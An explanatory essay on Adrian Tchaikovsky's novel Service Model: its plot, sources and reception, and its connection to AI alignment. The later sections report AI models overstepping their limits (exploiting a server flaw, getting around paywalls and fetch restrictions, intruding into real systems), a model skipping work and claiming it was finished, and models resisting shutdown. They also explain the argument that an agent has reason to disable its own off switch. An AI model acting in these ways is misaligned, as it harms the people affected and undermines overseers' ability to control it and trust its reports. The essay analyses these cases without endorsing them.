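# Service Model by Adrian Tchaikovsky: a robot valet, literal obedience and AI alignment

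## The novel, its story and its sources

*Service Model* is a satirical science fiction novel by the British writer Adrian Tchaikovsky, who also wrote the *Children of Time* series. Tordotcom published it in the United States on 4 June 2024, and Tor published the British edition the same month. The main character, Charles, is a robot valet who cuts his owner's throat during the morning shave and does not know why. He leaves to get repaired, finds that human society has collapsed while its machines still follow their old instructions, and spends most of the book looking for someone to serve.

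In 2025 the novel was listed for three of the main science fiction awards but won none of them. The Hugo Awards' *2025 Hugo Awards* page lists it among the six finalists for Best Novel, along with Tchaikovsky's *Alien Clay*. The members of the World Science Fiction Convention, who vote on the Hugos, gave the prize to Robert Jackson Bennett's *The Tainted Cup*, as Reactor's *Here Are the Winners of the 2025 Hugo Awards* (2025) reported. *Service Model* was also one of six books shortlisted for the Arthur C. Clarke Award, a British prize decided by a panel of judges. SF Encyclopedia's *Awards Season 2025* (2025) names the winner as Sierra Greer's *Annie Bot*, another robot novel. *Service Model* came eighth among the science fiction novels in the Locus Awards, and Alexander Boldizar's *The Man Who Saw Seconds* came first, according to the Science Fiction Awards Database's *Locus Awards 2025*.

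Some readers connect the story to real artificial intelligence. One review, *'Service Model' by Adrian Tchaikovsky*, lists among the book's more serious subjects how hard, "and perhaps absurd", it is to try to create AI "alignment", which means making AI systems pursue what people intend and value. A system can follow the words of an instruction but miss its purpose, or it can do exactly what its makers wanted when they wanted something bad. Charles is a small comic example of the first kind of failure. Because of one badly worded order, he lays out fresh travelling clothes every morning for a man who never travels.

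### The plot

Tchaikovsky reveals two facts only near the end, but the story is easier to follow if you know them from the start. The Wonk, the odd, ramshackle robot who becomes the valet's companion, is a human woman in disguise. The valet never decided to kill anybody; a computer system that used to run the courts, now called God, took control of him remotely and made him do it.

Reviews are an unreliable guide to whether the Wonk is a robot or a human. Mogsy, in *Book Review*, calls her a robot, as does *'Service Model' by Adrian Tchaikovsky*, perhaps to protect the surprise. SuperSummary's *Service Model*, a synopsis that runs through the epilogue, states that she is human. Others hint at it. Horton, in *Hugo Novel Ballot Review*, remarks that the reader will see at once what the Wonk really is. On BookWyrm's *Service Model* page, a reader suspects Tchaikovsky of taking a tip from Daniel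 H. Wilson's *How to Survive a Robot Uprising*, to disguise yourself as a defective robot.

The story begins in a manor, where Charles works through a daily list of duties for a master who has not left home in 2,230 days. He gets his information from House, the computer system that runs the manor and passes messages between its robots. In the opening chapter, available on BingeBooks' *Service Model* page, he notices red stains on the white upholstery of a car he has just cleaned. House reports more stains on a teacup and on the laundry. Charles traces them to his own hands, then finds his master dead in bed. According to SuperSummary, his recordings show him cutting his master but contain no record of him deciding to do it.

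A police robot, Inspector Birdbot, investigates out loud for a human audience that isn't there. Charles confesses several times, but Birdbot cannot accept a confession without a motive, so he records the death as an industrial accident. House sends the valet to Diagnostics for repair and takes back his uniform and his name, since both belong to the manor. From this point he is Uncharles, though the Wonk only gives him that name later.

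Diagnostics has a queue of several hundred broken robots that has not moved for years, because one case needs approval from a senior human official and none are left. The Wonk, who is posing as a diagnostician, tells Uncharles that he has the Protagonist Virus, which she believes has given some robots free will. He doesn't believe her and obediently goes on to Data Compression, where a machine crushes robots into small cubes. The Wonk drags him off the conveyor just before a raiding party of robot librarians smashes through the wall and destroys the machine.

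Uncharles next goes to the Conservation Farm, an underground complex where nearly 14,000 people act out the working life of an earlier age, including a pointless commute. Its human administrator, Doctor Washburn, takes Uncharles on as his valet. The Wonk breaks in through the ducts and Washburn catches her, but the Library has deleted the Farm's records, so Washburn can no longer prove that he is in charge. The Farm's orderlies haul him away to join his captives.

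Uncharles and the Wonk travel on to the Library, a fortress in a mountainside where robots claim to preserve all human knowledge. But the librarians have broken the whole collection into binary digits and sorted them, with all the zeros before all the ones, so nobody can read any of it again. Uncharles points out a contradiction in their rules, and they shut down or walk into their furnaces. The Wonk had come to find out why civilisation fell, but she leaves without an answer.

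In the wasteland outside, Uncharles picks up a signal from God, which offers him work and warns him to leave the Wonk behind, so he goes alone. God sends him to a bunker with no master in it, then to a band of feral humans who try to crucify him, and finally to King Ubot, a robot warlord whose army destroys itself. The Wonk follows him all this time and talks to him through a homemade transmitter, but he takes her voice for his own internal simulation of it.

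They go together to see God in a ruined civic building, where 22 robots sit in a waiting room with numbered tickets that nobody has called in decades. God tells them that there is no Protagonist Virus and that robots never became self-aware. It blames the collapse on the people in power, who abandoned everyone that automation had put out of work. God then sentenced the surviving rich to death and executed them by taking over their robots through weaknesses in the firmware. The man in the manor was one of those it killed. God takes control of Uncharles again and makes him start strangling the Wonk. She tears off her helmet and shows a human face. Uncharles cuts his own communications, which are God's only means of controlling him, and tells the other robots in the room to do the same.

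Uncharles and the Wonk use a military tank to destroy God's transmitters but leave God running. In the epilogue they are managing a small administration from its old seat. The Wonk works behind a curtain so that visiting robots will think a powerful AI is guiding them. God stays on as an adviser, and they screen its output carefully. Construction robots have begun to rebuild for human inhabitants. Uncharles still maintains that he is only a valet.

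### The part titles

The book has five parts, whose titles look like robot serial numbers: KR15-T, K4FK-R, 4W-L, 80RH-5 and D4NT-A. Digits replace some of the letters (4 for A, 5 for S and 8 for B, for example), and when read aloud the titles sound like Christie, Kafka, Orwell, Borges and Dante. The references are easy to miss. Broken Engines' *Service Model* (2024), a review of an advance copy, contains the line "I have no idea what those designations mean", though Nataliya, a reviewer on Goodreads, had worked out all five names by the eve of publication. The names correspond to the five stops that Less Accurate Grandmother (2025) counts on the journey: the estate, the central offices, the farm, the library and God.

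The manor section is a country-house murder mystery in the style of Agatha Christie, with a body upstairs, a staff of servants and a detective who reasons aloud in front of an audience. *'Service Model' by Adrian Tchaikovsky* compares Birdbot to Poirot. Tchaikovsky changes the formula by having the culprit confess immediately, but the confession helps no one.

Franz Kafka wrote about people waiting for authorities that never deal with them. The hero of *The Castle* spends the whole novel trying to reach the officials who could settle his position. The robots at Diagnostics are stuck in much the same way, except that their officials no longer exist.

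The Farm comes from George Orwell. Its inmates are called "conscripted volunteers", a phrase that would fit the official language of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Washburn keeps art and decent food for himself while everyone else lives on fungus, rather like the pigs in *Animal Farm*, who keep the milk and apples for themselves.

The Library's central joke comes from "The Library of Babel", a 1941 story by Jorge Luis Borges. Borges imagines a library that holds every possible book of a certain length. Its shelves contain every truth and every falsehood, so readers can find nothing they can trust. Tchaikovsky's librarians end up with the same problem, because their heap of loose zeros and ones could be put back together as any text. In Strange Horizons, Gautam Bhatia also compares the scene to Isaac Asimov's story "Liar!", in which a contradiction likewise destroys a robot.

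Dante's *Divine Comedy* is the loosest fit. It is a journey through hell and purgatory to heaven, with a guide for most of the way and a vision of God at the end. Uncharles crosses a wasteland with a voice in his head that could pass for the guide, and a court computer takes the place of the vision of God.

### The spaceship and the napkins

Tchaikovsky himself brings up a sixth writer, Douglas Adams, as a source. In an August 2026 interview with Bishop in *Dystopian Sci Fi Books*, he retold a short scene from *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, the second of Adams's comic *Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* novels. Zaphod, one of the main characters, is on a world where civilisation has completely collapsed, and he finds a starship still waiting to take off with its passengers in suspended animation. The ship will not leave because it is short of lemon-soaked paper napkins. Zaphod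 objects that no society is left to make any. The ship calmly replies that another civilisation will arise some day and will in all probability invent lemon-soaked paper napkins, and then they can go.

It is hard to say which step here is wrong. The ship has a rule about napkins, it has no napkins, and given enough time some may well turn up. But the reasoning leaves out the purpose of the napkins, which was the comfort of the people the ship is now keeping unconscious indefinitely. Tchaikovsky told Bishop that this "robotic 100% logic, 100% nonsense position" was something he really wanted to explore. *Service Model* in effect expands that scene into a novel, extending the ship's way of reasoning to a whole society of machines and telling the story from the point of view of one of them.

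A book about the end of civilisation, with only purposeless robots left over, could have been very depressing, but Tchaikovsky thinks that "if you want to go bleak, you should go funny". He credits that lesson to the fantasy writer Joe Abercrombie, but he took the book's style from Douglas Adams. At least one smaller detail also echoes Adams. An automatic door in *Service Model* has waited all its life for somebody to open it and is deeply pleased when Uncharles finally asks, and *'Service Model' by Adrian Tchaikovsky* traces it to the happily sighing doors of the *Hitchhiker's Guide*.

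### Reception

Ordinary readers liked the book. About three quarters of its roughly 18,600 Goodreads ratings are four or five stars out of five, and only one in twenty is below three.

Reviewers were more divided, mostly over whether the book is funny and whether its episodes add up to a novel. Folk-Williams, in *Service Model by Adrian Tchaikovsky*, praised the "brilliant comic wit" of the early chapters, especially the police investigation. He had expected a hilarious satire, but found that the book raised increasingly serious questions as it went on, and he counted it among the highlights of his reading year. Mogsy gave it two and a half stars out of five. She found the satire mostly forced and the five parts disjointed, uneven in pace and at times "a little bit preachy", and she thought the literary references were too shallow to carry the philosophical weight Tchaikovsky wanted from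 them.

Horton's opinion was somewhere in between. He enjoyed the two leads and was moved in places, but he thought some scenes were too obviously written to make a satirical point, and he found the *Wizard of Oz* joke with the curtain very predictable. Broken Engines made the same complaint more strongly, comparing the novel to John Bunyan's religious allegory *The Pilgrim's Progress*, "and not in a good way". The reviewer saw everyone Uncharles and the Wonk meet as a sock puppet for some ethical or philosophical question, and found nothing in the story plausible as a real event.

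## Obeying the letter of an instruction

Literal obedience means doing what an instruction says even when the person who gave it plainly meant something else. The spaceship waiting for its napkins is one case. Tchaikovsky gives several more in his opening chapter, which BingeBooks reprints in full. Most of what Charles does on the morning of the murder is useless, and he can usually trace this to something his master once told him.

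### Three orders

Charles checks his master's travel arrangements last thing every night, so he already knows that there is no journey the next day. He checks them again as soon as he switches on, because two years earlier his master, having forgotten his own standing instructions, told him always to do so first thing in the morning. Presumably his master wanted to avoid being unprepared for a trip. The order was pointless even then, since the evening check already served that purpose and his master had been at home for about four years. He has now been there for 2,230 days, a little over six years, and has never withdrawn the order. Charles doesn't raise the matter, because an unnecessary job is just another item in his task queue, the ordered list of his daily duties.

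The order about travelling clothes is older, dating from the last time the two of them went anywhere, 2,235 days ago. The master phrased it so loosely that it covers every day. Each morning Charles dusts down yesterday's unworn suit, hangs it up, sets out an identical one and checks that the shiny shoes are still shiny. He strongly suspects that this is a mistake and that his master most likely meant only the days when he was travelling. But Charles reasons that "Nobody wanted to be corrected by their valet", and he regards it as his job to obey the words of an order, not to interpret the intentions behind them.

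The third order concerns the daily schedule that Charles has a standing duty to file every evening. More than two hundred days ago, his master shouted that there was no point in filing schedules for a man who never did anything, so Charles might as well delete it. The master obviously meant that Charles should stop filing them. Charles and House both see that it would be more efficient to delete the original instruction, but neither has the authority to overrule the master. So Charles files a schedule every evening and then deletes it.

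This causes more trouble the next morning. Charles asks House to pass the schedule to the maid of the lady of the house, and House replies that there is no schedule. Mildly disconcerted, he tries to report a fault, but House no longer accepts fault reports about this and refers him to the special instructions, where he rediscovers what his master shouted. He then sends the maid a message saying that there is no schedule, which House can't deliver because there has been no lady of the house for more than seventeen years. The master wanted to save them both some bother, but his order left the filing in place and added a deletion and a failed fault report.

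### Knowing better

Charles understands his master fairly well, unlike the literal-minded machines of the usual joke. He guesses correctly what the clothes order meant, sees through the schedule order, and has even worked out that his master prefers to start the day in a bad temper. When the master grumbles about his morning reading and declares that he won't keep up the subscriptions, Charles recognizes this as a complaint, not an instruction to cancel them, so the same disappointing articles arrive the next day. In each case he can tell what his master wants but has no permission to act on it.

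An episode about staff inspections supports this reading. The robots used to line up once a week for the master to look them over. Charles inspected them beforehand so thoroughly that the master never found a speck of dust and eventually stopped coming. House then cancelled the inspections under a rarely used cost-saving measure. Sorting out the schedule would have taken no more intelligence than that, but House had no rule that let it drop an unused order.

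Four things go wrong in the manor, and they need different remedies. Vague wording is the obvious one, but it explains only the travelling clothes and, up to a point, the schedule. The order to check the travel arrangements every morning was clear, so better phrasing would have changed nothing.

Orders that nobody withdraws cause more of the damage. If every instruction had lapsed after a year unless the master renewed it, nearly all of this work would have stopped. But some duties that seem pointless exist for a reason. The master told Charles that all three of his vintage cars must be ready at any moment, and Charles has driven him in them five times. Cleaning them every day is extravagant, but it is what the master asked for and meant, and an expiry rule might have left him with a dirty car on one of those occasions.

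The valet also lacks the authority to act on his own reading of an order. With it, he would have put the travelling suit away within a week, but he might also have cancelled the subscriptions, even though his master seems to enjoy complaining about them. Anyone who gives a servant this freedom has to trust the servant's guesses, including the ones nobody checks.

The last cause is that Charles has no way to report waste. Every day an old subroutine reviews his duties and suggests improvements, such as leaving the same clothes out for several days running. No task in his queue lets him pass these suggestions on, so he stores each report with all the earlier ones, which adds to the waste. This would be the easiest fault to fix, since the master would still make every decision and Charles would only have to mention once that nobody had worn the suit for six years. But the fix also depends on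 the master acting on what he hears, and he often complains about Charles's face but has never got round to ordering a different one.

At first, Charles's literal obedience only creates some laundry. Then he finds bloodstains on the clothes he has just laid out, and he has a subroutine for that too. His master is already dead, but Charles asks House to send a footman to him with apologies for the delay.

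### The detective, the queue and the archive

On the road Uncharles meets the same fault in whole institutions. Inspector Birdbot's insistence on a motive would be a reasonable guard against false confessions in ordinary police work, and it could have been useful here too. Charles has no motive because God was controlling him, and a detective who asked why the motive was missing might have discovered this. Birdbot doesn't ask, and records the death as an "industrial accident".

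The investigation also leaves Charles stuck, according to SuperSummary. One protocol blocks every task connected with his dead master, while another stops him from clearing those tasks from his queue. Birdbot orders him to Decommissioning, and he escapes only because House had already ordered him to Diagnostics and the earlier order takes precedence.

The one case holding up Diagnostics needs approval from a human official of Grade Seven. Making a senior person responsible for difficult decisions is sensible, but nobody specified what to do when none were left, and the diagnostician has no authority to put the case aside and see the next robot. The same rank returns later as a joke, when Uncharles gets into the Library by giving Doctor Washburn's name, because the records there show a pending promotion that grants Washburn temporary Grade Seven privileges. The robots check the record of a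 person's authority but not the person, so it makes no difference to them that Washburn is by then a prisoner on his own Farm.

The Library takes literal obedience furthest. When its raiders smash the compressor at Diagnostics, they declare that destroying information is an inexcusable crime, but they have destroyed their own entire collection by sorting its digits.

To see why, it helps to look at how a computer stores text. It keeps everything as a row of binary digits, or bits, each of them a 0 or a 1. In ASCII, a common code for English text, each letter takes up eight:

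- CAT is 01000011 01000001 01010100
- RAT is 01010010 01000001 01010100

Both words contain sixteen zeros and eight ones. If you sort either of them the way the librarians do, you get 000000000000000011111111, and you can't tell from that row which animal you started with. All 735,471 rows of 24 bits with exactly eight ones sort into this same row. Sorting destroys the order of the digits, which held the meaning, and keeps only the count. For the whole Library, that leaves two numbers, the total of zeros and the total of ones, which would fit on a slip of paper.

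The librarians think nothing is missing, since they can account for every digit. Uncharles uses another of their rules against them. The Chief Librarian offers to preserve his memories in the archive, but the Library allows no duplicates, so it must then delete Uncharles. He replies that the bits in the archive could be arranged in any sequence, including the one that encodes his memories, so in that sense the archive already holds countless versions of them.

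This leaves the Chief Librarian with no good answer. If every possible arrangement of the bits counts as part of the collection, then the Library already has everything, has broken its own ban on duplicates many times over, and has no use for Uncharles's data. If possible arrangements don't count, then the Library has nothing, and the librarians have committed the crime they accuse others of. Nobody can recover the books by rearranging the bits, because that would require knowing the original order, which amounts to already having the books. The review *'Service Model' by Adrian Tchaikovsky* describes the paradox slightly differently, saying that an archive of all possible knowledge must contain several conflicting versions of itself. The Chief Librarian freezes, and the inner Library shuts down with him. The original human staff might have pointed out the mistake, but they are dead, and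 Uncharles and the Wonk pass a chamber containing their bones on the way out.

Charles knows that the travelling suit is useless, whereas the librarians seem to believe they are preserving knowledge and show no sign of doubt until Uncharles speaks. More authority would have solved most of Charles's problems, but it would only have helped the librarians sort faster.

### Readers who apply it to AI

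The review just quoted is by Yevgeniy Brikman, the reader who called AI "alignment" hard and perhaps absurd. He thinks much of the book's humour comes from robots that follow instructions rigidly, like a comic version of Isaac Asimov's robot stories. He lists alignment among the book's themes, along with inequality and bureaucracy, but doesn't develop the point.

Charles's code requires him to have a human to serve, even when there is no human in sight. Keith Law (2025), in *Service Model*, reads this as a comment on the limits of "AI" (the quotation marks are his) and on "our misplaced faith in these tools to think for us", and sums it up as garbage in, garbage out. That summary fits the order about the travelling clothes, where a badly phrased instruction produces a silly result. It fits the schedule less well, because there Charles and House worked out the right answer but weren't allowed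 to use it.

GeekDad's review, *'Service Model' by Adrian Tchaikovsky* (2024), treats the novel as a warning about how hard it is to design AI. The reviewer attributes the collapse to an accumulation of well-intentioned logical inferences rather than to an evil genius. This describes the manor well but God poorly, since God calls its own conduct "malicious compliance".

Alignment researchers don't seem to have discussed the novel at any length, so the connection comes mainly from reviewers and general readers. But researchers have long worried about this kind of failure. *Alignment Is Proven To Be Tractable* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, collects some of the older statements. One compares the problem to King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. His wish was granted literally, so his food and family turned to gold too.

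The comparison made sense for the AI systems of the time. Programmers trained them to maximise an explicitly written score, which often left out something that mattered. In one game, an agent learned to lure its opponent into following it off a cliff. This earned enough points for an extra life, so the agent repeated it forever. Unlike Charles, the agent had no information about what its designers intended.

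### Current models

Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are different because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they pick up how people use words before anyone trains them to follow instructions. Further training then teaches them to do what a user wants. The LessWrong essay cites an early success, InstructGPT. Human judges preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion and lacked this training.

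According to the essay, language models can now reliably work out which of several meanings a person intends, and they often ask when they can't tell. In its example, a child asks where to find the farm that the family dog went to, and the model correctly infers that it should send the child to ask their parents. A model like this, told to have travelling clothes ready, would very probably take the order to cover days of travel. Charles understands the order the same way, but the model would also act on that understanding. The essay calls alignment "tractable" rather than solved, because the good behaviour is still brittle and people can bypass it with deliberate tricks.

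So the most familiar part of the comparison is out of date. When recent models go wrong, they often do so in nearly the opposite way to Charles. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of behaviour by the company's model Claude:

- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
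- It worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it uses to fetch web pages.

Anthropic judged that Claude's unintended actions on US government websites had minimal real-world impact. In the oddest case, reported in IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 used a form to send a police department a tip about a homicide. The tip began "I may have information regarding this case", and the model left the name and contact fields empty.

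Charles probably wouldn't do any of this. If he came to a page that asked for a fee he had no authority to pay, he would stop, and might wait there for years. When two of his orders conflict, he looks for a routine that satisfies the wording of both, so he ends up filing schedules in order to delete them. Claude, by contrast, completed its task in some of these cases by getting around a restriction. The link shorteners come closest to literal obedience, if the shortened links kept to the wording of the limits while defeating their purpose. But Claude used its workarounds to get a job done, whereas Charles follows the letter of an order even when that means a great deal of extra work.

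You could still argue that these models are being literal about the task. Anthropic had earlier assessed more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. It found that the models never strayed from trying to solve the exercise they had been given, and in some cases tried to stop. When the company altered one transcript to give the model stronger evidence that it was dealing with the real world, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and attacked anyway. This narrow attention to the task somewhat resembles the valet's, but Charles pays the same attention to all his other rules, including the ones that get in his way.

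Charles does every item on his list, even the ones he knows to be worthless, but AI models can also fail by leaving out work they were given. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a 2026 post from an AI safety organisation, draws mostly on work with two Claude models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. On large and loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 often skipped the harder parts and then said it had finished. The writer thought there was about a 70% chance that this behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year.

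According to the Redwood post, if you asked the model whether it had completed the full instructions, it would typically admit at once that it hadn't. So it could apparently recognise what the user wanted, but that wasn't enough to make it do the work. Charles also understands intentions without acting on them, but he isn't allowed to act on them, whereas training seems to have given the model habits that got in the way. In a 2014 passage quoted in the LessWrong essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned against waiting until AI could easily understand our intentions before working on its values. A system might understand our intentions and still not adopt them.

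The question of authority carries over as well, but the remedies are opposite. The manor would run better if Charles had more freedom to act on his guesses. Anthropic responded to its models' workarounds by giving them less freedom, cutting off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it was confident that it could control its agents, as Dmytro Sizov (2026) reported on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. In both cases, it would have been simpler to check with whoever gave the instruction. Charles could have asked whether his master still wanted the suit, if he had a task that let him ask, and Claude could have reported that the data was behind a fee. A language model can ask in plain English, but it has to choose to do so even when it could continue without asking.

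Orders that nobody withdraws are harder to test on present systems. The LessWrong essay points out that language models lack effective long-term memory, so developers only need to keep them on course until the context, the text a model is working from, resets. The essay argues that this makes them the easiest possible version of the alignment problem. House has been running for longer than Charles, without a reset, and has accumulated so many special requests and prohibitions that it takes as long as a human blink to answer him.

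## Service as a robot's only purpose

After his master dies, Uncharles has nobody to obey, and he spends most of the book looking for a new master. Literal obedience doesn't explain this search. He behaves as though he wants to serve someone, although he would deny wanting anything.

### What Uncharles wants

Tchaikovsky's narrator repeatedly describes states that look like feelings, then retracts the description. Uncharles often has a reaction "that nobody would design a valet to feel", a phrase that SelfAwarePatterns' blog review *Service Model* (2024) highlights. Readers can take this as Uncharles reflecting on himself or as a narrator commenting on a machine from outside, so they are fairly free to decide how much of a mind he has.

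The phrase is a weak argument against his having feelings. It shows at most that his makers didn't intend him to have them, and a machine can have traits nobody intended, such as House's slowness.

The robot valet certainly has something that functions like a want. Nadya Mercki, who reviewed *Service Model* for the British Fantasy Society, notes that adding tasks and ticking them off saves his processors from overloading. Finishing a task relieves him of a load, but a task he can neither finish nor drop continues to burden him. After the murder, his queue is full of such tasks, and SuperSummary calls his condition a "torment".

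In *What We Misunderstand About Robots*, a 2025 Nautilus interview, Tchaikovsky pointed out that human feelings depend heavily on hormones from the gut and other organs. Uncharles has no organs, so if he feels anything, it probably relates to his task queue. Tchaikovsky, who also writes novels about intelligent spiders, told Bishop that he doesn't want to write "a person in a spider suit", and he took the same approach to his robot.

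### Three views of his last decision

Uncharles believes that he only follows priorities. Tchaikovsky describes him to Bishop in much the same way, as a machine whose directives are sophisticated enough to let him improvise and even make a long plan to get an owner again. He wouldn't think of doing anything that doesn't serve his task queue. *Adrian Tchaikovsky - Service Model* (2025), a post on the blog Resolute Reader, agrees that he simply looks for the next thing on his to-do list.

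The Wonk thinks Uncharles has free will. She has a reason to want this to be true, since according to Publishers Weekly's *Service Model* she hopes to find self-aware robots and build a better society with them. Her explanation is the Protagonist Virus, and her main evidence for it is the murder, which she regards as his first act of self-determination. But God was controlling him at the time, so the murder isn't evidence of free will. God says there is no virus. It may not be trustworthy, since it has been using robots to commit murder, but the plot gives the virus little support beyond a hint in the epilogue, where Uncharles quietly influences every robot that links with him, "as though it were catching".

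Folk-Williams sees agency, choice and free will in every situation Uncharles lands in, and doesn't need a virus to explain them. After the murder, for example, Charles reasons that kitchen robots get another chance when they break the dishes, so a valet shouldn't lose his place after killing only one master. Folk-Williams takes this as a sense of fairness, which robots aren't supposed to have.

Another example is the queue at Diagnostics, which Uncharles walks straight past. A commenter on SelfAwarePatterns objected that machines don't decide to jump queues, because they only have triggers for various actions. The blog's author replied that Uncharles does appear to be different, because all the other robots stay in line until he arrives, and most stay even after a few have followed his example.

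But a task could explain both cases. Uncharles had been ordered to report to Diagnostics, and he would never have done so by standing in a line that didn't move. The argument about the dishes could be a step in a plan to get his job back. To tell the three views apart, you need an example of him doing something that no task calls for.

His last decision, to cut the communications through which God is making him strangle the Wonk, comes closest. SuperSummary states that no task or directive leads to this. He also gives up the way he has been finding jobs, because God's offers of work reached him as a signal.

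You could still defend the valet's own account, but the defence implies that he follows something wider than a list of tasks, which is more than he admits. He has spent the whole book looking for a human to serve, and when the Wonk tears off her helmet, he finds one in his hands. A general disposition to look after humans might make him stop, even though no task in his queue requires it.

The Wonk may have been right about Uncharles, but her evidence was wrong. Folk-Williams's reading fits the scene best because he sees it as one more choice in a long series, although the scene can't prove that the earlier ones were choices too. Tchaikovsky told Bishop that even at the end it is an open question how far Uncharles is a thinking being and how far he is "simply sentient and following a complex logic chain".

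### Three job offers

The jobs God finds for Uncharles, which Horton calls three wishes, show what he needs from an employer. The first is in an underground bunker much like his old manor, but nobody lives there. This placement fails too, so he seems to need a person to serve, not just duties such as laying out clothes.

The feral survivors who come next are people, but they don't want their clothes laid out and have no use for a valet.

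King Ubot does want followers, but he is a robot himself, and his soldiers scavenge parts to keep fighting endless battles. (His name probably refers to *Ubu Roi*, Alfred Jarry's 1896 play about a greedy and murderous king.) Like the manor's morning routine, the war gives robots orders and constant work but achieves nothing except its own continuation.

A suitable master would therefore have to exist, want a valet and be human. Uncharles has already served one who met all three conditions, Doctor Washburn at the Conservation Farm, and that job also failed.

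### The Farm

Washburn insists that his new valet call him "Master". Outside his comfortable rooms, the Farm's conscripts travel to their meaningless jobs through tunnels with artificial rain. Officially, the Farm is a living history project that preserves the working day by having people act it out.

Charles's mornings of useless tasks are funny partly because he doesn't mind them. The people conscripted to the Farm do the same kind of work, and for them it is a prison sentence. A robot valet needs a full list of tasks to keep his processors in order, but the conscripts have to work only because somebody has decided that a proper human life consists of travelling to a job and back, whether or not the job produces anything.

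Mercki reads the novel as partly about people today who have to work like robots, and about the senseless tasks that humans invent for themselves. Library Journal's review more harshly describes the humans' attempts to find purpose as "greater and lesser hells of their own making". The Farm fits both descriptions better than any other place in the book. It is also an awkward comparison for readers with dull office jobs, who may have laughed at Charles for checking the travel arrangements.

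Washburn falls because he told Uncharles to "be proactive". After Washburn captures the Wonk, Uncharles treats that instruction as grounds for getting the system password from Adam, the orderly. Uncharles lacked this freedom to interpret orders at the manor, and he now uses it to help someone his employer has locked up. The system then shows that the Library has left nothing in the records but its own coordinates, and Washburn's authority disappears along with everything else.

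Something similar happened to Charles when House took back his name and uniform. Charles and Washburn each had his position only because a system gave it to him. Charles accepted the loss calmly and went to report for repair, whereas the orderlies have to haul Washburn away. Washburn had been content to let a database determine who had to work and who gave the orders, as long as he was among those giving them.

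### The crusher and the off switch

After Diagnostics fails him, Uncharles asks so many questions about when service might resume that the central computer decides he is wasting its resources. It sends him to Data Compression. He gets onto the conveyor that leads to the crusher and doesn't try to get off.

In the Nautilus interview Tchaikovsky argues that there is nothing strange about this, and that we are wrong to assume a real artificial intelligence would try to stop people turning it off, as Skynet does in the *Terminator* films. His argument runs roughly as follows:

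1. Humans don't want to die because evolution favoured creatures that avoided death, since they had more chances to leave offspring.
2. An artificial mind doesn't have that history.
3. Intelligence doesn't bring a wish to survive with it, however rich the intelligence is.
4. So an artificial mind would only want to stay on if somebody told it to.

Some AI researchers have made the same case. Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, told an audience at New York University that AI systems won't care about being switched off because they lack an instinct for self-preservation, according to Inverse.

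The first three steps are reasonable, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. It assumes that a wish to survive can only come from evolution or from an instruction, but it could also come from having another goal. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2016) argues that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play chess once it is off. People have often told him that this "only applies to evolved systems". He replies that it applies to anything that is trying to accomplish something, including companies and committees.

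In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell contradicts Tchaikovsky almost word for word. He writes that a machine's drive to preserve itself follows from having any purpose, and is neither innate nor built in by humans. A robot told only to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, because it can't fetch coffee once it is switched off.

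The argument depends on what kind of goal the machine has. Omohundro's *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) deals with systems that maximise expected utility. They score every possible outcome, weight each score by its probability, and choose the action with the highest total. Suppose a chess robot expects to win 80 of its next 100 games, but there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off halfway through. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 76 wins. If it disables the switch, it can expect 80. It should therefore be willing to give up anything less than four wins to get rid of the switch, even though it has no fear of death.

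A machine that works through tasks carries out the next item on its list, then moves on to the one after. If the next item is to report for crushing, the machine completes it by being crushed. It doesn't compare a world in which it goes on working with one in which it doesn't.

Uncharles is mostly this second kind of machine. But his plan to find a new owner aims at an outcome, and he can't achieve it if he is crushed into a small cube. He must understand this, so ignorance doesn't explain his calm. This matters because, according to the Alignment Forum's entry *You can't get the coffee if you're dead*, Russell's argument only covers agents that can see that being shut down would stop them from getting the coffee.

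According to SuperSummary, he reasons that compression will put an end to the tasks he can't fulfil. The crusher is ideal if he wants as few unfinished tasks as possible, because it immediately brings the number to zero. It would be a disaster if he wanted to complete as many tasks as possible. Omohundro allows for exceptions of this type, which he calls "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning yourself off, but says they aren't relevant for most real systems. Wanting to finish a to-do list doesn't sound perverse, but for a machine whose list has become impossible, it can amount to wanting to turn itself off.

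Folk-Williams describes the scene a little differently. He writes that Uncharles "tries to convince himself" that the crusher would be an appropriate fate, which suggests that part of him needed convincing.

Tchaikovsky is right that an artificial mind needn't care about being switched off, and he has written a believable example. He goes too far when he says that only an instruction could make it care. Step two is also weaker for today's language models because, although they didn't evolve, they learned from the writing of people who did. In experiments reported in 2025, several advanced models sometimes resisted or subverted shutdown even when instructed to allow it, according to a news summary quoted in Clarke (2025), *AI Shows Evidence Of Self-Preservation Behavior*.

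Russell's remedy is to build machines that aim to realise human values but are never certain what those values are. If a human reaches for the off switch, such a machine treats this as evidence that it was about to do something wrong, so it has a reason to leave the switch working. It might have behaved more sensibly than Uncharles at Data Compression, because the decision to crush him was made by a computer to save itself some trouble, and so was very weak evidence of what people value.

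### Whether to build a willing servant

Charles's makers built him to serve and gave him nothing else to care about. This is no worse than building a dishwasher if he is only a machine, but if he is conscious, it looks a lot like slavery, even though he doesn't object.

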